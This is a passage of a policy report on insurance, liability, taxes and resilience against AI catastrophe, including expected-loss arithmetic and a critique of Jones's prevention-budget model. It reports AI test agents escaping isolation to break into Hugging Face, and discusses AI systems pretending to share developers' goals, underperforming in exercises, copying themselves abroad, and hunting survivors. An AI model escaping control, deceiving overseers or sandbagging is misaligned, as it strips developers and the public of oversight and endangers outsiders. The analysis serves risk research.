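Trout's framework compares developers' behaviour with and without insurance. He starts with how far their incentives fall short without it, since this is the most that insurance could correct. He then asks how much of the shortfall insurers would correct after allowing for moral hazard, which depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

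Insurers generally make more effort with a few large customers than with many small ones. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent leaks sometimes made pollution worse, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made accidents less common.

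Trout therefore wants to require insurance only for catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. He would leave routine product failures to the ordinary market, where customers already punish unreliable products and several companies now sell insurance. A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would insure the largest developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns.

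With a single insurer, money spent on safety research would benefit all the customers who paid for it. Members of a mutual could also watch one another, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer does. But the members are competitors, so they could agree on weak standards, or on strict ones that keep out a new rival. A mutual that refused to cover a dangerous model would also stop one of its owners from selling it. Trout acknowledges that such cooperation raises antitrust problems.

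Any such scheme depends on liability, because an insurer has no claims to prevent if courts would not make the developer pay. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, from California's expert group on AI, suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they cause. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) objected that it probably could not.

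Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could be expensive for the people it protects, because many victims already have health insurance and would pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, which most existing policies exclude or cover only up to a low limit. It therefore supports keeping the mandate narrow.

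### Lessons from cyber, nuclear, pandemic and terrorism insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much more sceptical because of what happened in cyber insurance. An insurer can reduce claims by making accidents rarer or by making them harder to prove. After a data breach, the insurer often brings in lawyers, who hire the technical investigators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in earlier research that these lawyers often discouraged investigators from recording their findings, in case a plaintiff obtained them. This protected the customer in court but made it harder for anyone to learn from the breach.

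Trout calls this the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail. It is partly why he prefers strict liability, which gives companies less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. But a company could still hide evidence that its system caused the harm, and causation may be hard to establish when many AI agents act together.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account of the history of cyber insurance, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. CSIS, however, says the market matured without developing the means to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but not make customers reduce it. Both accounts can be right. An insurer can ask whether a customer's staff need a second code to log in, and easily check the answer, but no comparable question would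 establish whether a developer can control its next model.

Trout reviews cyber insurance alongside three other kinds of catastrophe cover. The table combines his findings with the evidence above.

| Risk | How well insurers priced it | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Fairly well overall, but most policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes | Disputed |
| Nuclear accidents | Well, with a stable supply of cover | Probably positive, especially after Three Mile Island |
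| Pandemics | Well in life insurance, badly in cover for interrupted business | Little to gain, since a policyholder can't prevent a pandemic |
| Terrorism | Not at all before September 2001, better once they modelled it | Mixed, since protecting one target may endanger another |

Trout concludes that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they know what to look for, and badly when nobody had considered the disaster. An AI catastrophe is at least partly the first kind, because experts have described many ways it could happen. But insurers do not always cover the risks they know about. Before 2000, they pressed customers to fix the date bug in older computers, but also excluded the resulting losses from their policies.

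Insurers can price a risk well without preventing accidents, and only the nuclear case offers much evidence that insurance did both. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Yet the Three Mile Island accident happened at a plant it insured. Afterwards, plant owners set up their own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect one another's plants. The mutual's customers must belong to INPO, whose inspections now affect their premiums.

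A government regulator backed this system. INPO once forced out two top executives of a plant owner by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. AI developers don't need a comparable federal licence, so an AI mutual couldn't make a similar threat unless the mandate provided for one. The plant owners also organised themselves only after an accident, although the law had already made them share the cost of one another's disasters.

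### Whether care at one developer protects the rest

If one stadium installs barriers, terrorists may attack another stadium instead. The first stadium is safer and its owner may deserve a lower premium, but the total risk might hardly change. Stadium owners can therefore spend too much on barriers that mostly shift the risk to other stadiums.

The opposite is true of a loss of control over AI. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 4.9%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to about 4.4% for everyone, including its rivals, but that developer still faces a 3.9% chance of disaster from the other four. Each developer therefore has reason to spend too little on reducing its own risk, since most of the benefit goes to other people and its rivals create most of the danger it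 faces.

An insurer that covers all five developers gains from precautions at any of them and from research that all of them can use, whereas an insurer that covers one developer gains only from that developer's precautions. This is a better argument for a single mutual than the extra money it could pay out, which would still be tiny compared with a worldwide loss.

Some AI risks do resemble terrorism. A criminal who can't get one company's model to help with a cyberattack may try another company's. Customers can move too, so a developer that delays a release to test it may lose business to one that tests less. A mutual could prevent this among its members by holding them all to the same minimum standard, but criminals and customers could still go to a foreign developer outside the scheme.

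### Damages for near-misses

No insurer will cover a $100 trillion loss, and no court could collect damages for one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A court would award them after a near-miss, when an AI system did limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe and the developer could still pay. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would combine this with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

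In the simplest version, the award is the expected loss from a catastrophe divided by the expected number of near-misses. Suppose the $1 trillion developer has a 0.01% annual chance of causing the $100 trillion loss and averages one near-miss every five years. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so each near-miss should cost the developer $50 billion. A precaution that halves both risks would then save it $5 billion a year in expected damages, which equals the precaution's value to society. Without the damages, the precaution would be worth only $50 million a year to the developer.

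The method fails at the 1% risk in the original example, where the expected loss is $1 trillion a year. Each award should be $5 trillion, but a court could take only the $1 trillion the company is worth. The precaution would therefore be worth roughly $100 billion to the developer, about twenty times what it was worth before but only a fifth of its value to society.

Weil's scheme also depends on near-misses happening, and he accepts that it would not work well if the people running AI companies expected few of them. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. To address this, Weil would base the award largely on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Better isolation of a model during testing would count for much more than a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting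 customers. Courts would have to estimate this reduction in risk for disasters that have never happened.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards should be ten or more times the compensation. A $50 billion award for an accident that did $10 million of damage would be 5,000 times the compensation. The court did uphold a $10 million award in 1993 in a case with only $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But judges have never taken potential harm into account on anything like the scale of a $50 billion award.

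Near-miss liability is one way to make developers bear the cost of uninsurable risks. A regulator could also require precautions directly, or a government could charge for the risk in advance, so a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI overstates the case when it calls near-miss liability the only way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier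 signs of an escape, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Seven months earlier, Trout had used a very similar accident, in which a model under test escapes and commits cybercrimes, as an example of a catastrophe that market pressure does little to prevent.

The break-in is a good candidate for near-miss damages. OpenAI survived it with plenty of money to pay an award, and better isolation and monitoring would reduce the risk both of another break-in and of a larger loss of control. But a court would have to decide how close the incident came to catastrophe, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

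In its lawsuit, filed on November 16, 2026, California instead argues that OpenAI misled the public and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices.

None of these payments would reflect the size of the possible disaster. The state's unfair competition law generally allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty dangerous tests would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, while a million misled customers could cost it $2.5 billion. Profits are a poor measure too, because an internal test may earn nothing directly. The order to change its practices could matter most, because it would bind OpenAI regardless of the size of the possible loss.

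According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 such incidents happened in a year and each led to damages, dividing the $10 billion expected loss in the earlier example among them would make each award $125 million, which a large developer could easily pay. But people can sue for damages only if they have been harmed, and many of these incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so near-miss liability would not cover many of the incidents that reveal most about the risk. If only one incident led to a successful claim, that award would have to be the full $10 billion.

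Near-miss damages would also give developers a reason to keep incidents secret, since disclosing one could make them liable for large sums. The state already accuses OpenAI of withholding details. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots report their mistakes to that system partly because the regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations. A government that wanted both honest reports and near-miss damages would probably have to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself.

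### What developers have said about liability

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in, and that it wanted strong safety standards for the whole industry. He did not say who should pay when an AI agent harms an outsider.

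Developers have been more willing to accept liability to their own customers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of their AI products. Such promises help sell the product, whereas a promise to compensate strangers after a disaster would not. This fits Trout's view that the market protects customers better than everyone else.

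In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's S.B. 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Anthropic asked legislators to rely less on enforcement before any harm and more on liability afterwards, and cautiously supported an amended version. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, limits penalties to $1 million, about 40 minutes of OpenAI's projected revenue for that year. The European Commission has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. With liability this limited, insurers have less reason to demand precautions.

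### A state fee based on a survey of experts

A government could charge developers for the risk before any accident happens. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed a compulsory state programme in which each developer would pay a fee based on its risk of causing a disaster too large for private insurers to cover. Since there are no past claims, the government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves.

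Experts might answer carelessly or slant their answers to suit an employer. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. It rewards honest answers even when nobody can check whether they are correct.

1. The government asks each expert a multiple-choice question, such as whether a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe next year is above or below 1%.
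2. Each expert also predicts what share of the other experts will choose each answer.
3. The government compares the actual shares with the average predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted. If 30% choose "above" and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who chose it scores the logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. If 70% choose "below" and the average prediction was 80%, everyone who chose it scores the logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13.
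4. Each expert gets a further score for the accuracy of their predictions. The best possible score is zero, for predicting the shares exactly.
5. The government pays the experts according to their total scores and uses their answers to set the fee.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is above 1% expects some colleagues to have found the same reasons for believing it. She therefore expects "above" to be a more common answer than people who disagree with her will predict, so she thinks her honest answer is the most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members start from similar assumptions.

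Developers would have a strong reason to lie anyway. If the fee equals the expected loss, lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.9% saves the developer in the original example $100 billion, far more than any reward for taking a survey. The government could ignore each developer's answers about itself, but would then lose the inside knowledge it wanted. Honest answers can also be wrong, and experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

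A fee equal to the expected loss could also close the company. At a 1% risk of a $100 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 trillion, everything the developer is worth. But the government could lower the fee without weakening the incentive to be careful, which depends on how much the fee falls when the risk does. If the government subtracted a fixed $500 billion, the developer would owe $500 billion at a 1% risk and nothing at 0.5%. A precaution that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would still save the developer $500 billion, the same as the precaution's value to society.

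### Insurance or a tax

Near-miss damages are closer to a tax than to insurance. They give the few people hurt in a small accident far more than those people lost, and give nothing to the victims of a later catastrophe. Developers couldn't always insure against these damages, since California and several other states don't let insurers pay punitive damages.

Trout's fee is partly insurance, because the state would cover claims against the developer if people survived the disaster. Extinction would leave no claims to cover, and Trout calls the fee "effectively a Pigouvian tax", a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to impose on others. Unlike with a payment to everyone in advance, the government would keep the money and could spend it on safety research, reducing the risk directly.

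A tax can make developers more careful even if no claims are paid, but it gives the government no way to discover that the rate is wrong. An insurer that charges too little for warehouse fires soon loses money and raises its prices, whereas a government that charged too little for the risk of extinction would see no losses until extinction occurred, when it would be too late to correct the rate.

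## Limiting the harm once an AI disaster has begun

A government can also spend money in advance to make an AI disaster less harmful, for example by storing food or training engineers to run the power grid without computers. These measures are self-insurance for a whole society, and AI researchers usually discuss them as resilience. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. This definition is broader than self-insurance, because a system that resists a shock completely suffers no loss.

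Suppose a faulty AI control system would black out a region for ten days, costing $2 billion a day. If engineers working by hand could restore power in two days, the loss would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion. At a 1% annual chance of the fault, the engineers would save an average of $160 million a year. If the fault struck every region at once, each region with its own engineers would still save $16 billion. Unlike insurance, manual controls and stored grain reduce the total loss, so they don't depend on someone outside the disaster being able to pay.

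### Backups and stockpiles

Each measure helps with some AI disasters and not with others.

| Measure | A disaster it would soften | A disaster it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Manual grid controls and local generators | A faulty AI model causes a blackout | Attacks on fuel deliveries continue for months after the generators run dry |
| Cash and offline card payments | A cloud failure stops electronic payments | AI-driven fraud or a market crash wipes out people's savings |
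| Radio and separate communication networks | A software fault disables mobile phones | Convincing fake messages spread on the backup network too |
| Emergency response teams | A cyberattack spreads over several days | An attack does its damage within minutes |
| Medical stocks | Someone uses AI to start an epidemic of a treatable disease | The disease is new and the stored drugs don't work |
| Food stocks | Shipping stops for three months | An AI system takes lasting control of farmland and ports |
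| Refuges | An epidemic kills almost everyone outside | An AI system searches for the survivors |

AI is making some of these backups harder to maintain. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI increasingly helps to run power grids, transport and communications, while data centres themselves need power, water and telephone lines. A blackout could disable the software that engineers would use to end it. Pendleton et al. also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. A utility that wants manual control as a backup has to keep paying people to practise it.

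Manual control is also only part of a response. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, operators need to isolate a faulty model along with its data and permissions, preserve evidence, work with the supplier and keep the service running. The survey found only fragments of such a plan in existing research.

Companies have too little reason to pay for these measures themselves. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies make society more vulnerable when they deploy AI agents. For example, a bank that replaces its clerks with agents saves their wages, but its customers suffer much of the harm if the agents fail and no one else can serve them.

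It is also unclear how well the measures would work. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Research on natural disasters and public health suggests that preparation reduces harm, but there is little direct evidence about AI.

### Whether a refuge limits a loss or prevents one

A refuge is a shelter where people could outlive a disaster and then rebuild. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a global catastrophe that would kill everyone outside refuges, and that refuges for 10,000 people would save their occupants in one in ten such catastrophes. The table compares these refuges with a prevention programme that stops one in ten such catastrophes from starting, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion.

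| | Neither | Refuges | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 10 fewer | 8.2 million fewer |

If the loss is measured in deaths, the refuges are a weak form of self-insurance. They save ten lives on average, worth $100 million at $10 million per statistical life. If the loss is extinction, they are self-protection and reduce the risk as much as the prevention programme does. Someone who cares only about people alive today would therefore pay very little for refuges, while someone who also values the survivors' possible descendants might pay a great deal.

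The calculation assumes that the survivors recover. If half of the groups that emerged later died out, the chance of extinction would be 0.95%. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would survive. The researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that new shelters would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already give humanity some protection. The one case in ten should include only catastrophes that none of these people would survive.

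### Prevention, response and resilience

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global catastrophe. Resilience, in their narrower sense, makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. Backup power mostly belongs to response, and refuges belong to resilience. Both are self-insurance against the initial catastrophe, but all three layers are self-protection against extinction.

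The probability of extinction from a given danger is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once both have failed. If each is 10%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%.

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction, p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how hard each is to halve. If g is 50% and e is 1%, lowering g to 25% has the same effect as lowering e to 0.5%, although the first change looks far larger. For a big asteroid, g is close to 100% because the damage is global almost immediately, so money spent on response would mostly be wasted. In other cases, each layer offers some cheap improvements that run out as spending grows, so a large budget should usually cover all three layers, while a small budget may do more good if spent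 on one.

The layers can also interfere with one another, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model. For example, travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment.

One of their examples is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Prevention is difficult because nobody foresees the danger, and response is difficult because the system's power grows in a few large steps. Resilience is difficult because, unlike an epidemic, which might miss an island by chance, the system is trying to reach everyone and is intelligent enough to work out where people plan to hide.

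### When the layers fail together

The formula is correct for any danger, as long as g and e are the failure rates in cases where the earlier layers have already failed. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results is a mistake, because an AI system capable enough to defeat prevention is more likely than an average system to defeat the other layers too.

Suppose each layer fails in 10% of tests. Suppose also that some systems are so capable that every layer fails against them, while the layers fail independently against the rest. In the table, only the share of these superior systems changes, and each layer's overall failure rate stays at 10%.

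| Share of superior systems | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If 5% of systems are superior, the risk is 50 times the product of the three test results. Half of the systems that defeat prevention are superior, so response fails against 53% of the systems that reach it. Resilience fails against 95% of the systems that get past response. Making resilience perfect against ordinary systems would lower the total risk only from 5.014% to 5%.

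Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, find a similar problem within the prevention layer. They compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, and ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Three techniques that are easy to add to current models share almost all of these conditions. One of the conditions is that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. The comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, so it cannot measure how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated.

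A less reliable extra defence can reduce risk more than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the existing defence. Suppose the existing defence fails 10% of the time. If a second defence fails 5% of the time, and only when the first has also failed, there is a 5% risk that both fail. A second defence that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would leave a 3% risk. Food that people can distribute without computers may therefore be worth more than a sophisticated logistics system that depends on the same cloud company as everything else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the simpler example of not keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

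### An island with dikes and a food store

Spending on one kind of defence can also weaken the case for another. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) study how a country divides its money between self-protection and self-insurance when it cannot buy outside insurance. They imagine an island where every flood causes the same loss. The islanders can build dikes to make floods rarer and store food in dry years to eat after a flood.

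Suppose a flood destroys 660 tons of food. The table uses Ihori and McGuire's flood frequencies and shows how much the islanders must store to eat equally well in wet and dry years, ignoring the cost of the dikes.

| Dikes | Floods | Stored each dry year | Stock when the flood comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every 2 years | 330 tons | 330 tons |
| 6 feet | Every 6 years | 110 tons | 550 tons |
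| 15 feet | Every 11 years | 60 tons | 600 tons |

The 6-foot dikes save the islanders 220 tons of food a year, and raising them to 15 feet saves another 50. A government that compared these savings with the cost of building would choose the right height.

Suppose one ministry runs the food store and another builds the dikes. The first stores enough to make wet and dry years equally good. The second then sees no benefit from preventing floods, because it treats what the islanders give up for the store as fixed. It builds nothing, and the islanders give up 330 tons every year. Ihori and McGuire describe this as moral hazard that a country inflicts on itself. They propose that the dike ministry count the savings on stored food as a benefit of its work.

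"Self-Protection versus Insurance against AI Catastrophe" concludes that governments tend to pay too much attention to self-insurance and too little to prevention. But its proof that prevention falls to zero assumes that each extra ton of food stored is as useful as the last. If large stocks spoiled, the islanders would be hungrier in flood years and the dike ministry would still have some reason to build. The result also can't apply to extinction, since no stock of food would leave people as well off as before.

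AI policy so far seems to have the opposite imbalance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that discussion of AI safety has focused almost entirely on prevention and aligning AI systems with human intentions. Ihori and McGuire's problem could still arise later. If a country built excellent backups for its power grid, its AI regulator might decide that blackouts would do little harm and require less testing, without considering what the backups cost.

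Ihori and McGuire also consider two allies whose spending protects both. If people worry less about risk as they grow richer, a country that benefits from its ally's spending may cut its own. The ally then spends more, and this can continue until one country supplies all the prevention or all the self-insurance. They see something like this between the United States and Japan, where American forces deter an attack and Japanese forces limit the damage if one occurs. Total spending is still too low, because each country ignores the benefit to the other.

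The model fits preventing AI disasters better than stockpiling for them. Safer development in the United States would protect people everywhere, so other governments may be tempted to leave the cost to Americans. A food stockpile in Japan mainly feeds people in Japan, which gives the Japanese government more reason to pay for it.

### The case for putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. If, as they expect, highly capable models remain widely available, safeguards at a few developers cannot be enough, because a criminal can use a model that lacks them. A hospital that can keep operating during a cyberattack is better off whichever model the attacker used.

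They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself, which would leave time to respond. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest opponents for assuming that a superintelligent system would easily overcome human and organisational obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also rejected treating AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

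The opposing view is that resilience would help little if the main danger is losing control to a superior system. Such a system could hide until it had disabled the defences it knew about, and could outlast any food store. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' description of an intelligent opponent supports this argument, although they still favour spending on all three layers in most cases. On the opposing view, the fact that resilience is neglected is no reason to spend more on it, because a neglected measure may also be useless.

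This argument is strong against refuges and food stores but weaker against backups that make it easier to switch AI off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure would cause harm, and that a society can prepare for this. Suppose a government sees a 1% chance that an AI system is about to cause $1 trillion of damage, which a one-day shutdown of the country's data centres would prevent. The shutdown's expected benefit is $10 billion. If it would cost $50 billion because hospitals and banks can't work without AI, the government should wait. If backups lowered the cost to $5 billion, it should order the shutdown. The backups are self-insurance because they reduce the harm from a shutdown, but they also serve as self-protection because they make it worthwhile to shut AI down before a catastrophe.

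Backups would let a government shut down an AI system on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier, when the system is less likely to have escaped. They would not always help, because a superior system might copy itself abroad before anyone shut it down.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two sides disagree mainly about how often a system that defeats prevention would also defeat every other defence. Researchers could measure this for current models by letting AI agents attack a replica of a power company with an isolated network, a response team and manual controls, and recording how often the later defences fail after the first has failed. A rate that stayed low as models improved would strengthen the case for resilience, while a rise towards 100% would strengthen the opposing view. An index of preparedness might count generators or food stores, but this would not show how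 often the later defences fail.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their isolation failed but people still stopped the attack. This is only weak evidence in favour of response, because the agents were not trying to take over anything larger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as crucial preparation for the next generation of AI. Resilience would look less promising if defenders needed longer to recover from each new generation of attacks.

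The speed of AI progress matters because people need time to respond to a disaster. If AI agents began to improve AI without human help, a system could become superior to humans before anyone had prepared for it. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Until machines can run power stations and chip factories without human workers, an AI system that harmed the people who maintain its hardware would also endanger itself.

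None of this evidence can fully settle the question before a superior system exists. A capable system might also deliberately underperform in an exercise, so a failure of the defences would be more informative than a success.

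## Setting a budget for prevention

Insurance payouts and food stores would help no one after extinction, so a government worried about extinction has to decide how much to spend on making it less likely. The simplest estimate uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. US output per person is about $86,000 a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed the Stanford economist Charles Jones about this question. By this measure, Americans would give up more than a year's output to remove the risk.

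The $100,000 is a ceiling because it is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 per person. The $100,000 also covers the whole period of danger, so it comes to about 12% of output a year if the danger lasts ten years and about 6% if it lasts twenty. Unlike the compensation that Soares wants developers to pay, a prevention budget also depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes.

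### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds that missing step. A typical person has income y, spends x on prevention and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u is the utility of consumption during the dangerous period, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β discounts V because it comes later. This is self-protection as Ehrlich and Becker defined it, except that the bad state has no survivors to miss the money. The risk falls with spending according to

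δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The starting risk, with no spending, is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, so (1 − φ)δ₀ remains however much people spend. N people each pay x, so total spending is Nx, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The term e^(−αNx) equals 1 when nobody spends and shrinks towards zero as spending grows. Each extra billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so it removes less than the billion before it.

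As in the Ehrlich–Becker model, spending is best when the cost of the last dollar, u′(c), equals its benefit, which here is the fall in risk times the value of surviving:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The slope of the risk curve is δ′(x) = −αNφδ₀e^(−αNx). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV/u′(c)

The left side rises with x, while the right side falls because people who have already given up a lot of consumption miss each further dollar more. The two sides can therefore be equal at no more than one value of x.

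In his baseline, Jones sets N and y to 1, so x is a share of income. The starting risk is 1%, spending can remove up to half of it, and the danger lasts ten years. He assumes spending one year's output would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. This makes αN −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93.

A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger has passed, so Jones scales the 180 down to 135, and discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about 122. With his utility function, u′(c) is 1/c². The condition becomes

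e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)²

The solution is x = 0.158. On these assumptions people should spend 15.8% of output on prevention every year for ten years, and the risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%.

### How the answer moves

The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption and keeps the others at their baseline values.

| Assumption | Best spending (share of output a year) | Risk that remains |
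|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
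| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger lasts 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The prevention budget rises with the starting risk and with the share of it that spending can remove. People should spend less if prevention works badly, because it is poor value, but they can also spend less if it works very well, because a smaller sum removes most of the removable risk.

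Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The starting risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. These figures give no weight to future generations. Adding one generation the size of today's population raised the average to 18.4%, and allowing a starting risk of up to 10% raised it to 20.7%.

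In 33% of the simulations the best budget was zero, because even the first dollar spent brought less than a dollar of benefit. Under Jones's rule of thumb, spending should be zero if ξ × T × R is less than 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would remove, and R is the value, in years of output, of removing all of that risk. In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall below 1 if money could remove only 10% of the risk, or if the starting risk were 0.1%. A budget of zero may therefore mean that the risk is tiny, or that it is serious but spending can't reduce it much.

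### A fault in the baseline

The baseline budget is more than prevention is worth. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost each American about $136,000, but even eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only $100,000 per person. The spending would remove a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The fault is a mismatch of units. The equation measures the value of survival in years of consumption, but it counts the cost of prevention for only one year, although people pay it in each of the ten. Jones used the same parameter values in slides from August 2025, and the abstract of the published chapter repeats the conclusion that at least 1% of output a year is justified in most cases. Counting all ten years of cost divides the right side of the condition by ten:

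e^(6.93x) = 0.42(1 − x)²

The left side is always at least 1 and the right side is always less than 1, so the best budget is zero. The first dollar spent on prevention brings only about 42 cents of benefit. The best budget would also be zero in most of the simulations.

The correction matters less at higher risks. Raising the risk from 1% to 10% offsets the division by ten, so the budget is again 15.8%.

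| Starting risk | Best spending by Jones's equation | Best spending with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

With the other assumptions unchanged, spending on prevention becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At a risk of 1%, it is worthwhile only if prevention costs less than Jones assumes or if the calculation includes later generations. Including one future generation, at the value Jones gives it, raises the corrected budget from zero to about 5% of output.

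Jones's comparison with COVID-19 has a similar weakness. The United States lost about 4% of output to measures against a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%, and he suggests that a comparable effort against AI would be reasonable. But Americans bore most of that cost within about a year, whereas the baseline budget adds up to 158% of a year's output. Jones also says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

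### Current estimates of the risk

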